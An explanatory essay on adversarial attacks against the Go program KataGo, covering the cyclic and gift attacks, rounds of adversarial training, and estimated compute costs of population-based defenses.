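The humanoids that Gleave and colleagues attacked played below human level and may have been exploitable only for that reason. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested this by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo plays far better than any human, but the paper's adversary beat it almost every time.

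### KataGo and the cyclic attack

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one color form a group. A player who occupies every empty point next to an opponent's group captures it and removes it from the board.

KataGo has a neural network that takes a position and outputs promising moves and each player's chance of winning. Before it moves, KataGo also searches, trying out sequences of moves and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The amount of search is measured in visits, and more visits mean stronger play. KataGo learns by self-play, training its network to predict the moves its search rates highest and who wins the game.

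The attack follows the same plan as the one on the humanoids, except that the attacker can also run the victim's network on any position. The adversary does this during its own search to predict the victim's replies, but it can't see the network's weights. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early versions of KataGo that did no search. As its win rate rose, they moved it to later versions and more search.

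The first adversary won by exploiting the rules: it got KataGo to pass when the score favored the adversary, then passed as well, which ended the game. Training it took only 20 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), but the attack worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and ran the attack again, and this time the adversary found the cyclic attack.

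The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the attack works. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

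The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour a move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Using a later estimate of KataGo's training compute, the share is 10%.

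The adversary is a bad Go player and loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot online. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, a large enough advantage for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

This extends the 2022 results by showing that superhuman skill does not remove the weakness. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which gave some reason to expect such cycles to matter less at KataGo's level. Unlike Laser Tag, Go has no hidden information that could explain the mistake, since the whole ring of stones is visible on the board.

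### Training on examples of the attack

KataGo's developers responded with light adversarial training. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-picked positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. They later added positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against the latest network, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different cyclic attack.

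More adversarial training did not solve the problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked the December 2023 network, which had received over twice as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo's developer added positions from those games to the training data, and the adversary's win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 75% at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They started from the adversary that beat the May 2023 network and used 293 more GPU-days, less than 1% of what KataGo's own training had used by then.

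The researchers also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It then needs to capture one back, but can't because Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. As a result, one of the adversary's groups that had been effectively captured survives. The gift adversary won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 512 visits, but won much less often when the network used more search.

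In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's post about the work, a KataGo developer reported that the network makes the same predictions in these positions whichever version of the repetition rule applies. The rule almost never affects the right move, and similar shapes in ordinary games are harmless, so self-play does little to teach the network the exception. Training on positions from the attack fixed this particular weakness, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network.

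### Nine rounds of attack and defense

If KataGo can learn to stop any one attack, a natural next step is to keep finding attacks and training against them until none are left. Tseng and colleagues tried this with iterated adversarial training. They began with the June 2022 KataGo network as the victim and the original cyclic adversary as its opponent. Each round had two steps:

1. Train the victim further, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary, which is frozen, and the rest against itself. Stop when its win rate against the adversary levels off.
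2. Freeze the victim and train the adversary further against it, starting with few victim visits and adding more as the adversary improves. Stop when the adversary wins most games at a chosen number of visits, or when the compute allotted to the round runs out.

The self-play games were meant to preserve the victim's ordinary skill, but they only partly did. After nine rounds, the victim lost 66% of games to the June 2022 network it had started from when both used 4,096 visits. The humanoid runner had similarly lost some of its ordinary skill through fine-tuning.

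In every round, the victim soon won more than 95% of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%, even against opponents that play Go very badly. It also kept its defenses against earlier adversaries, probably because games against them stayed in its training data. The final victim beat all the adversaries from the first eight rounds.

The ninth adversary, which the victim never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% as much compute as training the victim, counting the original adversary and all nine rounds of attack. The last round alone took 1,005 GPU-days, but an outside attacker couldn't run only that round, because it built on eight earlier rounds, each against a different version of the victim.

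Tseng and colleagues therefore also trained two adversaries against only the final victim. One started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. It still learned a cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished original adversary and did about as well.

| Victim | Adversary | Adversary's compute, as a share of the victim's | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
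|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separate, from early version | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| After nine rounds | Separate, from original adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

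The low win rates at 4,096 visits suggest that the nine rounds helped. The original adversary had progressed quickly from beating the undefended KataGo at low visits to beating it at high visits, while both of the separate adversaries stalled. But the victim was still easy to beat at 512 visits, a very high level of play and well above the 64 visits that Tseng and colleagues treat as superhuman. The ninth adversary also shows that some attacks work at high visits. The separate adversaries might have found one with longer training, since the original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

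The compute shares somewhat understate how much compute the attacks took relative to the defense. About three-quarters of the final victim's 28,296 GPU-days went to KataGo's ordinary training, before the nine rounds began. The defense added about 6,600 GPU-days, including those used to train the adversaries that the victim trained against. The separate adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 visits took 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the victim's total but 21% of what the defense added.

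The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A fine-tuned cyclic adversary still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, so convolution can't be the only cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely cause.

### A line of adversaries and a population

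Both Go papers cite Czempin and Gleave's work as a promising direction, but neither tests it. Wang and colleagues write that population methods, including PSRO and AlphaStar's league, "may be more robust than self-play", though they require more computation. Tseng and colleagues think that a method like PSRO, or like DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego by approximating a Nash equilibrium, might discover the cyclic attack by itself and remove the vulnerability through training.

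Iterated adversarial training, like PBRL, alternates between training a victim and training opponents against it, but it is not a test of PBRL because the opponents start differently. PBRL's opponents start from separate random weights. Each adversary in the nine rounds started from its predecessor's weights, and all of them traced back to one network that already knew the cyclic attack. By the last round, the victim's training data included games against nine different adversaries. These varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, but they all used the cyclic attack.

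Some evidence from Go suggests that the starting point matters. Tseng and colleagues started the gift adversary and one of the separate adversaries from the same early version of the original, saved before it used rings. The gift adversary found a new kind of attack and the other found another cyclic attack, although they were also attacking different victims. An adversary that began as a copy of KataGo made no progress in 50 million training steps, much like the humanoid attack that started from the runner's normal opponent. A population with independent starting points would not depend on one good or bad start.

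Independent opponents might still all learn the same thing. Wang and colleagues' first adversary learned the passing trick, and they found the cyclic attack only after blocking that trick. Eighty new opponents facing the undefended KataGo might mostly learn to exploit its passing too. The extra 79 would add little until the protagonist learned not to pass, and the opponents would start learning harder attacks only after that.

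Tseng and colleagues name two gaps in current methods: training isn't diverse enough, and defenses don't generalize efficiently from the attacks they have seen. Population-based training directly addresses the first, but it is much less clear whether it would help with the second. The variations between the nine adversaries hardly matter to a human, who can always respond by capturing the group inside the ring in time, but the victim had to learn each variation more or less separately.

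In the comment on *Beyond the Board*, the KataGo developer lists some of the ways cyclic positions differ, such as the size of the ring, whether it encloses safe space of its own, and how many empty points each group has left. These combine into an enormous number of cases to learn. Once an adversary finds one that works, it has little reason to look for others, so the developer expects each adversary to find only one or two. If so, 80 opponents might teach the protagonist 80 to 160 cases and leave nearly all the others unlearned.

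Czempin and Gleave suggested that training against many different opponents might push a network towards one general policy. Training KataGo against nine related adversaries wasn't enough to do this, which is some evidence against the idea, but a more varied population might work better.

Tseng and colleagues are cautiously hopeful about training on more attacks, because defending against a given attack takes little compute. Across the nine rounds, the victim's training took 282 GPU-days and the adversaries' took 5,114, about 18 times as much. They therefore recommend finding faster ways to produce varied attacks. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while attackers probe it, so that it is no longer a fixed target.

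### What PBRL might cost in Go

A rough calculation shows why nobody would undertake full-scale PBRL in Go lightly. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training had taken over 15,000 GPU-days. If the protagonist and each of n opponents cost that much to train, the total would be 15,000 × (n + 1):

- with 2 opponents, 45,000 GPU-days
- with 20 opponents, 315,000 GPU-days
- with 80 opponents, 1,215,000 GPU-days, or more than three years on 1,000 GPUs

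These figures are only illustrative, since no one knows how many opponents Go would need. Using Tseng and colleagues' later estimate of 21,681 GPU-days for the same KataGo network would raise them all by about 45%. But the V100 is an old chip, and current ones would need far fewer days.

The opponents could also take much less compute to train than KataGo. The original cyclic adversary used a small network and took 2,223 GPU-days to train, so 80 like it would take about 178,000, roughly eight times KataGo's own training by the later estimate. Using such opponents would mean dropping PBRL's rule of equal training for every agent. It would also work only if small opponents could keep finding weaknesses as the protagonist improved. The adversaries in Tseng and colleagues' experiment stalled, which gives some reason to doubt this.

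Fine-tuning a finished KataGo network against a varied set of adversaries would take even less compute. The separate adversary that won 81% of its games at 512 visits took 1,401 GPU-days to train, so twenty like it would take about 28,000, around five times what the nine rounds used. This would directly test whether variety among the attackers improves the defense.

### KataGo's robustness now

KataGo's developers have stuck with adding examples to its training. The *Extra Networks* page on KataGo's website describes training through 2025 to fix blind spots and misjudged positions. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator David Wu says the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some combination of a large enough ring and unusual surroundings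 will probably still defeat the network.

According to Wu, the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. A group is normally safe if it has two "eyes", separate enclosed spaces that the opponent cannot fill at the same time. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by looking at the points around it, but this can fail when a group loops back on itself. This sometimes fools people too, but they usually understand it after a few examples, while the network seems to need examples of almost every variation.

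Changing the network's architecture may also help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the cyclic adversary's attack probability was 24% against this network, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games. But these games came from an existing adversary, and KataGo had also become very good at stopping existing adversaries before new ones beat it.

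KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses KataGo, reports in *Transformers are here* that the new networks give significantly stronger analysis, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. This is a gain in ordinary strength, which did not protect earlier versions of KataGo from adversarial attacks. Measuring the new networks' robustness would require training new adversaries against them.
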